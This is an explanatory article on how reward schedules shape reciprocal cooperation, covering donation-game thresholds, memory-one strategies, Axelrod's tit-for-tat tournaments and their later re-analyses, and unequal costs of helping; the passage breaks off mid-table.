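# How Reward Schedules Affect the Evolution of Reciprocal Cooperation in Simple Agents

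## What is a reward schedule, and when does mutual help count as reciprocity?

Reciprocal cooperation is an exchange of help in which each party keeps helping because the other does. Biologists have proposed it to explain why unrelated animals feed, groom or defend one another. Game theorists study it with agents far simpler than any animal. These are programs of a few lines, or simulated creatures with small neural networks, that meet repeatedly and can help each other at some loss to themselves. Whether they end up helping depends partly on how they decide and partly on the reward schedule. This is the rule that assigns each agent a gain or loss for every act given or received, including how those gains and losses change with repetition.

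The best-known results come from computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The payoffs were the same in every round and for both players, and a simple copying rule, tit-for-tat, won. Help outside a tournament is seldom so regular. A second meal does less for a fed animal than the first did for a hungry one, and an act that is a small sacrifice for one partner may be a large one for the other. The regular case is still the place to start, because its arithmetic is short and each complication changes a specific part of it.

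### Two games

When one agent helps another, the helper (the actor) loses c and the agent it helps (the receiver) gains b. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) measures both in fitness, or reproductive success, which includes cultural as well as genetic reproduction. A habit reproduces culturally when others imitate it. If b is greater than c, the pair gains overall, but the actor still loses unless it gets something in return.

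The donation game reduces this to one decision. In each round both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, which means paying c so that the other receives b, or to defect, which costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player choosing the row earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

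Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 1 more. Two defectors nevertheless earn nothing, where two cooperators would have earned 2 each.

The donation game belongs to a larger family, the prisoner's dilemma, whose four payoffs have conventional letters:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

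The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives the usual definition as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The ordering makes defection the better choice in any single round. The second inequality means two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

The property R + P = T + S sets the donation game apart within this family. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) calls it equal gains from switching. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount, and raises the other player's by the same amount, whether or not the other player cooperates too. A player's total over many rounds therefore depends only on how often each side cooperated, not on when. Many prisoner's dilemmas lack this property. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an example in the same textbook chapter, defecting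 instead of cooperating gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. No single cost c describes that game, so a threshold written in c and b does not carry over to it directly.

### What repetition changes

In the repeated game, the same two agents play another round after each one with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9. Neither agent can tell which round will be the last, so neither can identify a round in which defecting would be safe.

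Suppose nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move. Could a player that always defects do better among them?

1. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. Each earns b − c per round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ).
2. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player receives b in the opening round. From then on its partner copies the defection and both get nothing, so the defector's total is b.
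3. Tit-for-tat does at least as well as the defector when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which rearranges to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, or an average of only one and a half rounds. At δ = 0.5, a tit-for-tat pair earns 4 each, more than the defector's 3. At δ = 0.2, the pair earns 2.5 each, less than the defector's 3. The threshold is c/b because withholding one act saves c now and, with probability δ, forfeits a returned act worth b.

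At exactly c/b the two strategies tie, which is why Nowak states the rule as a strict inequality. The same steps in the general prisoner's dilemma give δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) derives δ > c/b for direct reciprocity, where an agent helps a partner only if that partner has helped before. It derives the same bound for generalized reciprocity, where an agent that has received help from anyone helps whomever it meets next. The bound specifies how much future interaction an exchange needs, but not who must return the help.

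### Strategies that remember one round

Tit-for-tat is one of many memory-one strategies, in which each move depends only on the previous round. LaPorte and colleagues write these strategies as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The opening move needs a separate rule. In the table, the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

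| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three strategies behave identically with one another as long as nobody defects by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players does, its partner retaliates in the next round, just as the offender goes back to cooperating. The offender then copies the retaliation, and the two take turns defecting until another accident occurs. Generous tit-for-tat breaks this cycle by forgiving a defection with a probability that Nowak gives as 1 − c/b, or two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1.

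Win-stay lose-shift recovers from mistakes another way. It repeats its last move after a good result and changes after a bad one. If one of two players using the rule defects by mistake, it does well and defects again, while the other does badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly and switch back, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. The rule is weak against a constant defector because it cooperates every second round and loses c each time.

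Win-stay lose-shift also needs a longer future. A player who defects against it once collects b, then earns nothing in one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. Had the player cooperated, it would have earned b − c in both rounds. Cooperating is better only if δ exceeds c/(b − c), which is one half in the running example. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for agents that learn from their own rewards, with δ replaced by the weight an agent puts on future rewards. For grim trigger, which never cooperates again once its partner has defected, they recover c/b.

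Tit-for-tat fails their test. An agent learning against a tit-for-tat partner does best by always cooperating if it values the future enough, and by always defecting otherwise. Either way, it has no reason to learn tit-for-tat itself. The condition δ ≥ c/b therefore guarantees that an agent gains nothing by defecting against tit-for-tat, but not that agents will adopt the strategy or keep it.

### Lasting and arising are different problems

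In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common, without any agent having to work out which strategy is best. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), agents in a population play repeated games in pairs and add up their payoffs. Each agent then has a small probability of adopting a random new strategy (mutation). Otherwise, it picks another agent at random as a role model and may copy its strategy. The chance of copying is one half if the two earned the same and rises with the role model's advantage. This bias towards higher earners is selection. A mutant strategy invades when it earns more than the resident strategy while still rare, and so spreads.

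Without repetition, selection eliminates cooperation. Suppose 51 unconditional cooperators and 50 defectors all interact equally with one another, with b = 3 and c = 1. The fitness formulas in Nowak's 2006 review give a cooperator an average of 0.5 and a defector 1.53. Defectors increase because selection depends on how agents do relative to one another, even though a population of only cooperators would average 2 and one of only defectors would average zero.

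With repetition, two questions come apart. Can reciprocity last once it is common? Can it get started when it is rare?

The δ ≥ c/b condition determines only whether reciprocity can last against constant defectors. Biologists have a stricter standard, the evolutionarily stable strategy. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) defines it by two conditions. No mutant may do better against the resident strategy than the resident does against itself, and if a mutant does equally well, the resident must do better against that mutant than the mutant does against itself. Tit-for-tat fails the second condition. An always-cooperate mutant does exactly as well as tit-for-tat in every pairing of the two, so selection favors neither and always-cooperate can spread by chance. Once enough agents cooperate unconditionally, defectors can exploit them. In Nowak's 2026 simulations, populations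 typically lost cooperation this way, because reciprocators drifted into being too lenient.

Getting started is harder. A single tit-for-tat player among constant defectors pays c in the first round of each encounter and gets nothing back. It earns −1 where the defectors earn 0, and no value of δ helps, because there is nobody to reciprocate with. Now let a share p of the population play tit-for-tat while the rest always defect, and let agents pair up at random. A tit-for-tat player then earns p(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)c on average and a defector earns pb. Tit-for-tat comes out ahead once

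p > c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)].

For b = 3 and c = 1, the required share is one in eighteen at δ = 0.9. It rises to half the population at δ = 0.5, even though that δ is well above the one-third threshold, and to the whole population at δ = 1/3. Reciprocity can therefore survive well under a schedule that gives it almost no chance of appearing. In Nowak's 2026 model, defection persists until mutation happens to produce strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which then invade in clusters. This takes a long time when mutation is rare.

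### Help that is not reciprocity

Two agents can help each other without reciprocating. Leimar and McNamara use "reciprocity" only for an ongoing exchange between two individuals in which cheating would bring an immediate benefit and withholding help keeps cheaters in check. Both conditions matter when explaining what sustains cooperation between two agents, whether in a simulation or a field study.

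Help between relatives can evolve without being returned, because a gene that causes its bearer to help a sibling may be helping a copy of itself. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours such help when relatedness is greater than c/b. Relatedness is one half for full brothers and one eighth for cousins, so an act with b = 3 and c = 1 meets the condition for a brother but not for a cousin. The repeated game has the same threshold, but there it applies to the chance of another round instead of relatedness. A simulation in which neighbours are usually offspring of the same parent can therefore produce plenty of helping without reciprocity.

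Other help benefits the helper anyway. An animal that joins a flock to lower its own risk from predators also lowers its neighbours' risk, which biologists call by-product mutualism. In pseudo-reciprocity, an individual invests in another because the other, acting in its own interest, will then produce more useful by-products. The partner has no reason to cheat in either case, so nobody needs to police it. The reward schedule can determine which situation agents are in, as in an experiment with blue jays that Leimar and McNamara describe. Pairs of jays did not learn to cooperate when their rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma, but they did when cooperating brought a larger reward than defecting whatever the partner did. Their cooperation was not reciprocity, because it didn't depend on the partner cooperating in return.

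The founding papers drew these distinctions less sharply. Robert Trivers introduced the idea to biology in his 1971 article *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, which compared the payoffs of mutual helping and defection over a number of rounds. One of his three main examples was a large predatory fish that lets a cleaner fish pick off its parasites and then doesn't eat it, because it will need cleaning again. Another was the warning calls of birds, which may benefit the caller by teaching a predator that the area is not worth revisiting. Leimar and McNamara consider the cleaner fish explanation reasonable and see some support for the one about warning calls, but they classify only the third example, which concerns humans, as reciprocity in the strict sense.

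Ten years later, Axelrod and Hamilton's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) connected the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and to tit-for-tat. Axelrod and Hamilton stressed that the same organisms must meet repeatedly, and they suggested applications ranging from mutualisms between species to birds in neighbouring territories. Leimar and McNamara judge that the article offered no specific empirical evidence for any of these applications, and that its influence owes more to what it suggested than to what it demonstrated. That seems fair about the biology, but the article's precise formal account of when a conditional helper can persist against competing strategies does not depend on the examples.

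The cases are still hard to tell apart in living animals. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, a study of superb starlings, reports helping relationships that fit reciprocity. It also acknowledges that pseudo-reciprocity is generally hard to reject, because a critic can nearly always think of some by-product benefit, such as a future mate, a breeding position, or a larger group. The study argues that the two can operate together, since an animal with a stake in its partner's survival may still gain by choosing partners based on their past help. The cases are easier to distinguish in simulations, because the experimenter writes the reward schedule and can check directly whether an agent would have earned more by withholding help.

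### Schedules that are neither fixed nor equal

The derivation of δ ≥ c/b assumed that every act of help is worth the same as the one before, that its value does not depend on how much other help is being given, and that both agents have the same c and b. If any of these assumptions fails, the threshold changes or no longer applies.

The benefit of an act can fall with repetition. Let the repetition factor, r, be the fraction of its value that an act keeps each time an agent repeats it with the same partner. If r = 0.5 and the first act gives the receiver 3, the next two give 1.5 and 0.75. If each act still takes 1 from the actor, the third takes more from the actor than it gives the receiver, and the prospect of many more exchanges no longer makes helping worthwhile.

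A schedule can also depend on how the pair has behaved. In a donation game analysed by Geng and colleagues, the benefit stays high while both agents cooperate. If either defects, it drops in the next round and stays low until both cooperate again. The agents see only whether the benefit is currently high or low, but cooperating in both conditions is still stable if the weight on the future exceeds c divided by the difference between the two benefits. The drop in benefit penalises defection even if the partner keeps cooperating, so agents can sustain unconditional helping that would collapse under fixed payoffs.

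Returns can fall with the amount given at one time. When two agents contribute to something they share, the second contribution may add only a fraction w of what the first did. If a lone contribution earns its contributor more than it costs, but a second would add less than it costs, an agent does best to contribute when its partner doesn't and hold back when its partner does. The game is then a snowdrift game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone contribution never repays the agent who makes it.

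Finally, the amount an agent gives up to help can depend on its role. Suppose each of two agents receives 3 from the other's help, but the first gives up 1 to help and the second gives up 2. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating is worthwhile for the first agent if the continuation probability δ is at least one third, and for the second if δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.5, the second agent does better by defecting, even if its partner always reciprocates.

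## What did the tit-for-tat tournaments show, and how much did their scoring decide?

Robert Axelrod's tournaments used the payoffs of the textbook example above: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, offered the first results as a "primer" on playing the repeated game well. Tit-for-tat came first partly because of which programs entered and how the scoring combined their games, so the results don't support the general conclusion, which many readers drew, that tit-for-tat is the strategy to play. The case for never defecting first, as tit-for-tat does, has held up much better.

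### The first tournament

Axelrod (1984) describes the tournament's rules in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Fourteen game theorists from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology sent in programs. Each program played a round robin against every other program, a copy of itself, and Random, a program that cooperated half the time. Every game lasted exactly 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance. The program with the most points over all its games won.

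Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each score 600 points per game, and two that always defected would each score 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504. It was submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. The runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, averaged 500.

The top eight programs were all what Axelrod calls nice, and the other seven were not. A nice program is never the first to defect, though for this tournament Axelrod also counted programs that defected first only in the last few rounds. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Each nice program scored about 600 against each of the eight nice programs, including its own copy, so it did well in more than half its games.

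Programs that defected first often hurt themselves. Joss played tit-for-tat, except that it defected at random after one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves. In a game Axelrod prints between Joss and tit-for-tat, Joss first defected at random in round 6. The two programs then took turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after one defects by accident. Joss defected at random again in round 25, which started a second series of retaliations while the first continued, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, whereas steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

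### How a program that never wins a match came first

The five-point gap in that game follows from tit-for-tat's rule. Tit-for-tat defects only in the round after its partner defects, so by the end of a game it has defected as often as its partner, or one time fewer if the partner defected in the last round. Both players score the same in rounds where they make the same move, and when only one defects, the defector scores 5 points more than the other. Tit-for-tat therefore either ties or finishes 5 points behind, however long the game lasts.

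Tit for tat came first because the ranking added up points across games. The nice programs scored almost identically against one another, so their order depended on their scores against the other seven programs, mainly two of them. Axelrod called these two kingmakers because they did poorly themselves but largely determined which of the leaders won.

One kingmaker, Downing, estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after it defected, then chose the moves with the best expected long-run score. Its initial estimates treated the partner as unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat answered each move so consistently that Downing's estimates soon favoured cooperation. Most other nice programs reacted in ways that led those estimates to favour defection. Friedman, for example, never cooperated again after its partner defected once, and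 it scored 207 against Downing, close to the 200 for constant mutual defection.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, identify the other kingmaker as Graaskamp and reprint the full table of scores. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) The nice programs scored as follows:

| Nice program, by final rank | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Average over all games |
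|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tit-for-tat | 597 | 597 | 504 |
| 2. Tideman and Chieruzzi | 601 | 310 | 500 |
| 3. Nydegger | 158 | 433 | 486 |
| 4. Grofman | 309 | 376 | 482 |
| 5. Shubik | 271 | 348 | 481 |
| 6. S&R | 200 | 319 | 478 |
| 7. Friedman | 207 | 307 | 473 |
| 8. Davis | 194 | 307 | 472 |

Tit-for-tat was the only program to do well against both Graaskamp and Downing, and its victory depended on both being in the tournament. If we remove Graaskamp from the full table and average the remaining scores, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins with 514 to tit-for-tat's 498. If we remove Downing instead, Nydegger wins with 509 to tit-for-tat's 498. If we remove both, tit-for-tat drops to eighth out of thirteen, behind every other nice program. It still cooperates readily, but it scores lower than the other nice programs against Random and the remaining uncooperative programs.

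Axelrod tried other programs against the same field and found three that would have won instead of tit-for-tat. One was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row and averaged 532 points. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample entry, but nobody submitted it. The second, which looked ahead as chess programs do, averaged 520. The third was Downing, which would have averaged 542 if it had initially treated its partners as responsive.

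### The same scores in another format

Rapoport and colleagues tested how much the round robin mattered by changing the format while keeping every pairwise score. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five. The top scorer in each group went on to a final, which the program with the most points won. They computed the result for all 756,756 ways of assigning programs to the groups, with these results for the six most successful:

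| Program | Reached the final | Won the final |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |
| Shubik | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| S&R | 39.9% | 24.8% |

Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but it won only about a quarter of the finals it reached. The finalists were mostly nice programs, so the kingmakers could no longer help tit-for-tat. The eight nice programs still won 99.7% of all tournaments.

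The two most frequent winners benefited from the announced last round. Each scored 600 against tit-for-tat, which scored 595. They would get these scores by cooperating for 198 rounds, worth 594 points to each side, and then defecting in the last two. The defector gets 5 points and then 1, while tit-for-tat gets 0 and then 1. An advantage that small is enough to win a final when the other finalists cooperate throughout. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, S&R beat tit-for-tat and Nydegger by no more than a point.

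The same caution applies to the most striking result of the re-analysis. In a round robin of only the eight nice programs, S&R won and tit-for-tat tied for last, but their printed scores were only four points apart, at 4,794 and 4,790. The re-analysis is good evidence that tit-for-tat's first place was fragile. It is much weaker evidence that the two programs ahead of tit-for-tat had found a better way to sustain cooperation, since defecting at the end works only for a player that knows when the game will end.

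Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won instead of points, as many sports leagues do. Tit-for-tat then came last with no wins, and Feld, which had come eleventh on points, came first with twelve wins. Across all the programs, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional accidental moves, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

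Ranking programs by match wins favours different strategies from ranking them by total points. A program that always defects can never lose a match, because no partner can exploit it. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a constant defector won about 162 of its 175 matches. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most match wins. Axelrod's choice of total points is better for studying how cooperation evolves, because selection in the evolutionary models described earlier favours agents with higher payoffs, whether or not they beat the partner they met. His choice of field and format is harder to defend as a general test, because there is no reason to expect a natural population to contain the Downing and Graaskamp programs.

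### The second tournament

Axelrod sent entrants to the second tournament a detailed analysis of the first. Entrants from six countries submitted 62 programs, many of them written by computer hobbyists, and the field was 63 with Random included. To stop programs from exploiting the last round, the rules gave each game a 0.00346 chance of ending at each move (a continuation probability δ of 0.99654). In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand, from 63 to 308 rounds with an average of 151, and used the same five for every pair. Only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

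Nice programs again did better, taking fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen. Having learned from the first tournament, 39 of the 62 entrants submitted nice programs.

Some contestants concluded instead that a field full of forgiving programs was worth exploiting. A program called Tester defected in the first round. If its partner ever retaliated, it cooperated once and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it ended up defecting every other round. Tit-for-two-tats never retaliated, because Tester never defected twice in a row. Once that pattern set in, Tester averaged 4 points a round and tit-for-two-tats averaged 1.5. Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament, but when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, which used the same payoffs, it came 24th.

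Tester came only 46th, because it lost points when partners retaliated against its probing defections. Tranquilizer, which established cooperation before trying occasional defections, came 27th. Tit-for-tat did better than both. It answered a defection at once, so no program could exploit it for long, and it returned to cooperation as soon as its partner did.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". Niceness kept it out of unnecessary conflicts, retaliation discouraged further defection, and forgiveness made it possible to restore cooperation. Clarity let the other player recognise the strategy and see that cooperating was the best response.

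The tournaments support these four explanations to different degrees. Nice programs scored much higher than the others in the first tournament, and niceness had a correlation of 0.58 with score in the second. The evidence for prompt retaliation comes largely from a few exploitative entries in the second tournament, and a rule more forgiving than tit-for-tat would have won the first. Clarity is the hardest to assess. It can help against a program like Downing, which models its partner, but every contestant in the second tournament knew about tit-for-tat. Axelrod acknowledges that part of its success may have come from rivals designed to do well with it.

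### A simulated future

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if the second tournament were repeated and contestants abandoned weak programs to copy strong ones. All 63 programs began with equal shares of a population. In each generation, a program's share was multiplied by its average score against the current population, divided by the average score of the whole population. For example, a program averaging 3 points a round in a population averaging 2.5 would increase its share by a fifth.

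The eleven weakest programs fell to half their original share within five generations. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had almost disappeared. Tit-for-tat led throughout, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

The most informative case was Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice. Its share of the population grew for about 200 generations because it exploited weaker programs. As those programs died out, its score fell, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct. A single tournament could not have shown this decline, because every program in it meets the losers as often as the winners.

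One limit of the simulation is that it only changed how common each submitted program was. No new strategy could appear by mutation, which is why Axelrod called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary. It therefore did not test whether tit-for-tat could withstand rules that nobody had submitted.

The other concerns the payoffs. Raising every payoff by the same amount leaves the ranking in an ordinary tournament unchanged, but it slows this kind of selection. With 10 points added to each payoff, the program in the example above would average 13 points against 12.5, and its share would grow by only 4% a generation. Axelrod notes that the simulation is the only place in the book where the payoffs have to be absolute quantities.

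He also made six variants of the second tournament, each giving extra weight to different types of entry. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. This is a useful test of whether the mix of entries mattered, although all six variants used programs already submitted.

### Running the second tournament again

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs from the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and played the tournament 25,000 times. Repetition matters because some programs make random choices, and Axelrod had published the result of a single run.

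Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which placed third in the original tournament, won about 31%. Their average scores were close, at 2.878 and 2.861 points a round. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner, but Axelrod could well have announced a different one if the random numbers had been different.

Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, with added ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks whether its partner seems random or highly uncooperative, and if so, it switches to defecting.

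Most other rankings moved by three places or fewer. Champion, a strategy named after its author, fell from second place to twelfth, the largest change near the top. Knight and colleagues found an error in its surviving code that could let a counter carry over from one match to the next. They corrected it for their own runs but couldn't establish whether it had affected the original result.

They then added strategies from a modern software library to the original field. Tit-for-tat still came first in 85% of the possible tournaments with one newcomer, 61% with three, and 75% with four. A few extra entrants rarely stopped it from winning, mainly because the original programs cooperated so often, in 75% of all their moves. Many of their authors had written them with tit-for-tat in mind.

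Random errors had a larger effect. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed substantially. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the original contestants, because the rules gave them no reason to prepare for errors.

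### Larger and more varied fields

Harper and colleagues tested tit-for-tat against a much broader set of opponents. They ran a 200-round tournament among 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never came first. Automated training produced all eleven strategies with the highest median scores. In most cases, an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered candidate strategies and kept the ones that scored best. These strategies used lookup tables, small neural networks or other simple structures, and most used information from more than just the previous round.

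The trained strategies had an advantage in the tournament because they had trained against many of the same opponents. Although they were trained for the highest score, the best of them never defected first and cooperated steadily with other strong players. But they also exploited weaker players a good deal, having learned to retaliate quickly, and unlike tit-for-tat they could outscore an opponent.

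In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew random groups of 3 to 195 strategies and had each group play four kinds of tournament: a fixed length, a fixed length with accidental moves, a random ending, and a random ending with accidental moves. They repeated this about 11,400 times. For their main analysis of the last three kinds, they kept only tournaments in which the chance of an accident or an ending was at most 10% a round.

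No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. The closest measure to niceness in their main table is how often a strategy kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. Strategies that did so more often tended to rank better in fixed-length tournaments, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation fell to 0.34 with random endings and 0.21 with accidents. With both together, it was close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative (−0.09).

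The reason is probably that refraining from defection earns points through later rounds of cooperation. A short game leaves few such rounds, and accidents make conflict likely even between two cooperative players. The evidence supports niceness under most of the formats tried, but not as a rule for every repeated game. In tournaments with a fixed length, two of the top fifteen strategies gained an advantage by defecting in the last two rounds, much as Tideman and Chieruzzi's program seems to have done in 1980.

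Glynatsi and colleagues also recommend being clever and a little envious, whereas Axelrod had advised players not to be too clever or envy a partner's success. They recommend adapting to the population, retaliating quickly in short games, and being more generous where accidents happen.

The tournaments gave mixed support for generosity. Cooperating after being exploited was associated with a worse ranking in all four kinds of tournament, although winners in tournaments with accidents often did it about half the time. These patterns across existing strategies do not establish that making a given strategy more generous would improve its score.

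In most kinds of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average player in the same field, which may explain why tit-for-tat did so well early on. Tit-for-tat copies each opponent, so when no moves are accidental, it matches that average almost automatically, without keeping any record of the population. But this also means it cannot treat weak opponents differently from strong ones.

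### What if the payoffs had been different?

All these tournaments changed the players or the format and kept the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0. Those numbers, together with long games, created favourable conditions for reciprocity. With this payoff table, Axelrod shows that no strategy can do better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself if δ is at least two thirds. This is higher than the one half needed to deter a constant defector, because a player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. Such a player earns 5 and 0 in turn instead of 3 every round, so it does no better as long as

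T + δS ≤ R + δR, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

At that threshold a game lasts three rounds on average. Games in the second tournament averaged 151.

The payoffs also determine how many points two programs lose when they take turns retaliating. Under Axelrod's payoffs, each averages 2.5 points a round, three quarters of the way from mutual defection (1) to mutual cooperation (3). In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each would average 1, halfway from 0 to 2. A strategy that often sets off such cycles therefore loses relatively more in the donation game, even though both games are prisoner's dilemmas and the moves are the same, so there is no reason to expect strategies to rank the same in both.

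To support this, Rapoport and colleagues cite Kretz (2011), who simulated a long series of round robins while varying the payoffs, the number of rounds and how much the players could remember. They quote its main result, that "different strategies emerge as winners for different payoff matrices". Payoffs also affect how people play. In an experiment that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965, cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

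Rapoport and colleagues also propose an extreme case, in which a lone defector gains 200 points and its partner loses 200, while each player gains 1 for mutual cooperation and loses 1 for mutual defection. If tit-for-tat and a partner cooperate for 199 rounds and the partner defects in the 200th, tit-for-tat finishes with 199 − 200 = −1 points and its partner with 399. The researchers conjecture that tit-for-tat might not win a tournament with these payoffs. The arithmetic makes this plausible when the last round is known, but they did not run the tournament. Its result can't be calculated from the published scores, because a program like Downing takes the payoffs into account and might have played differently.

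## How do unequal costs of giving and receiving affect reciprocity?

Under Axelrod's payoff table, both players face the same payoffs and can help in every round. Outside a tournament, accepting help may take time or carry a risk, one partner may have to give up more than the other, and the same agent may repeatedly be the helper. Each of these differences changes the continuation probability δ required for reciprocity. In the donation game, a short calculation gives the size of the change.

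### One calculation for several schedules

Suppose an agent's partner plays grim trigger, so it stops helping for good after one refusal. By refusing to help now, the agent saves c and gives up everything it would have gained in later rounds. Let V be its average net gain per later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so helping is worthwhile if

δV/(1 − δ) ≥ c, which rearranges to δ ≥ c/(c + V).

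If both agents help in every round, V is b − c and the threshold is the usual c/b. The other rows of the table are derived from the same standard model, with b = 3 and c = 1, and are not experimental findings.

| Arrangement | V | Threshold for δ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents help every round | b − c | c/b | 1/3 |
| Receiving also costs k | b − k − c | c/(b − k) | 1/2 at k = 1 |
| A fair coin picks one actor each round | (b − c)/2 | 2c/(b + c) | 1/2 |
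| The agent is the actor with probability q | (1 − q)b − qc | c/[(1 − q)(b + c)] | 1 at q = 3/4 |

A cost of receiving, k, reduces the future gain from cooperation but doesn't change the temptation to withhold help, because an agent incurs k whenever its partner helps, whether or not it helps in return. To sustain cooperation, a relationship must last two rounds on average at k = 1, compared with one and a half at k = 0. At k = 2 the agents only break even by cooperating, so no relationship is long enough. The cost also makes cooperation harder to establish. With δ = 0.9 and k = 1, tit-for-tat outperforms constant defection once it makes up one ninth of the population, twice the share it needs at k = 0.

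Shifting part of the cost of help from the actor to the receiver makes reciprocity easier to sustain, even though the help is no more efficient, because only the actor's share creates a reason to refuse. For example, if an act gives the receiver 3 and costs the two agents 2 in total, the pair gains 1 however they divide the cost. The threshold is 2/3 if the actor bears the whole cost, 1/2 if they split it equally, and 1/3 if the actor bears only 0.5.

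### When one partner is worse placed

Suppose agent 1 gives its partner a benefit b₁ at a cost c₁ to itself, and agent 2 gives b₂ at a cost c₂. Each agent needs δ to exceed its own cost divided by the benefit it receives, which is c₁/b₂ for agent 1 and c₂/b₁ for agent 2. *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that mutual cooperation between unrelated partners requires δ to exceed the larger of these ratios, so the relationship must last long enough for the agent with the higher ratio.

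The agent more likely to stop cooperating can be the more capable one. If helping costs each agent 1, but agent 1's help is worth 3 and agent 2's only 1.5, agent 2 will continue at any δ above 1/3. Agent 1 will continue only if δ is above 2/3, because it gets less in return for the same cost.

A pair can sometimes sustain cooperation despite unequal costs by exchanging help at unequal rates. In the earlier example, each agent receives 3 when helped, but helping costs the first agent 1 and the second 2. One-for-one exchange needs δ of at least 2/3, so at δ = 0.6 the second agent refuses. Suppose instead that the second agent owes help in only three rounds out of four, chosen at random, and both agents know which rounds these are. By refusing when help is due, the second agent would save 2 but lose 2.25 in expected future gains. The first agent would save 1 and lose 1.875, so both do better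 to continue. Tit-for-tat would break this arrangement because it would refuse help after every round in which the second agent was allowed not to help.

Zhang and colleagues also ask what happens when unequal partners are relatives. They add to each agent's payoff its partner's payoff multiplied by their relatedness. Between equal partners, more relatedness always makes cooperation easier to sustain. Between unequal ones, their model gives a stranger pattern. For the pair with costs of 1 and 2, it works out as follows:

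| Relatedness | Most cooperative outcome in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | Both help if δ exceeds 0.67 |
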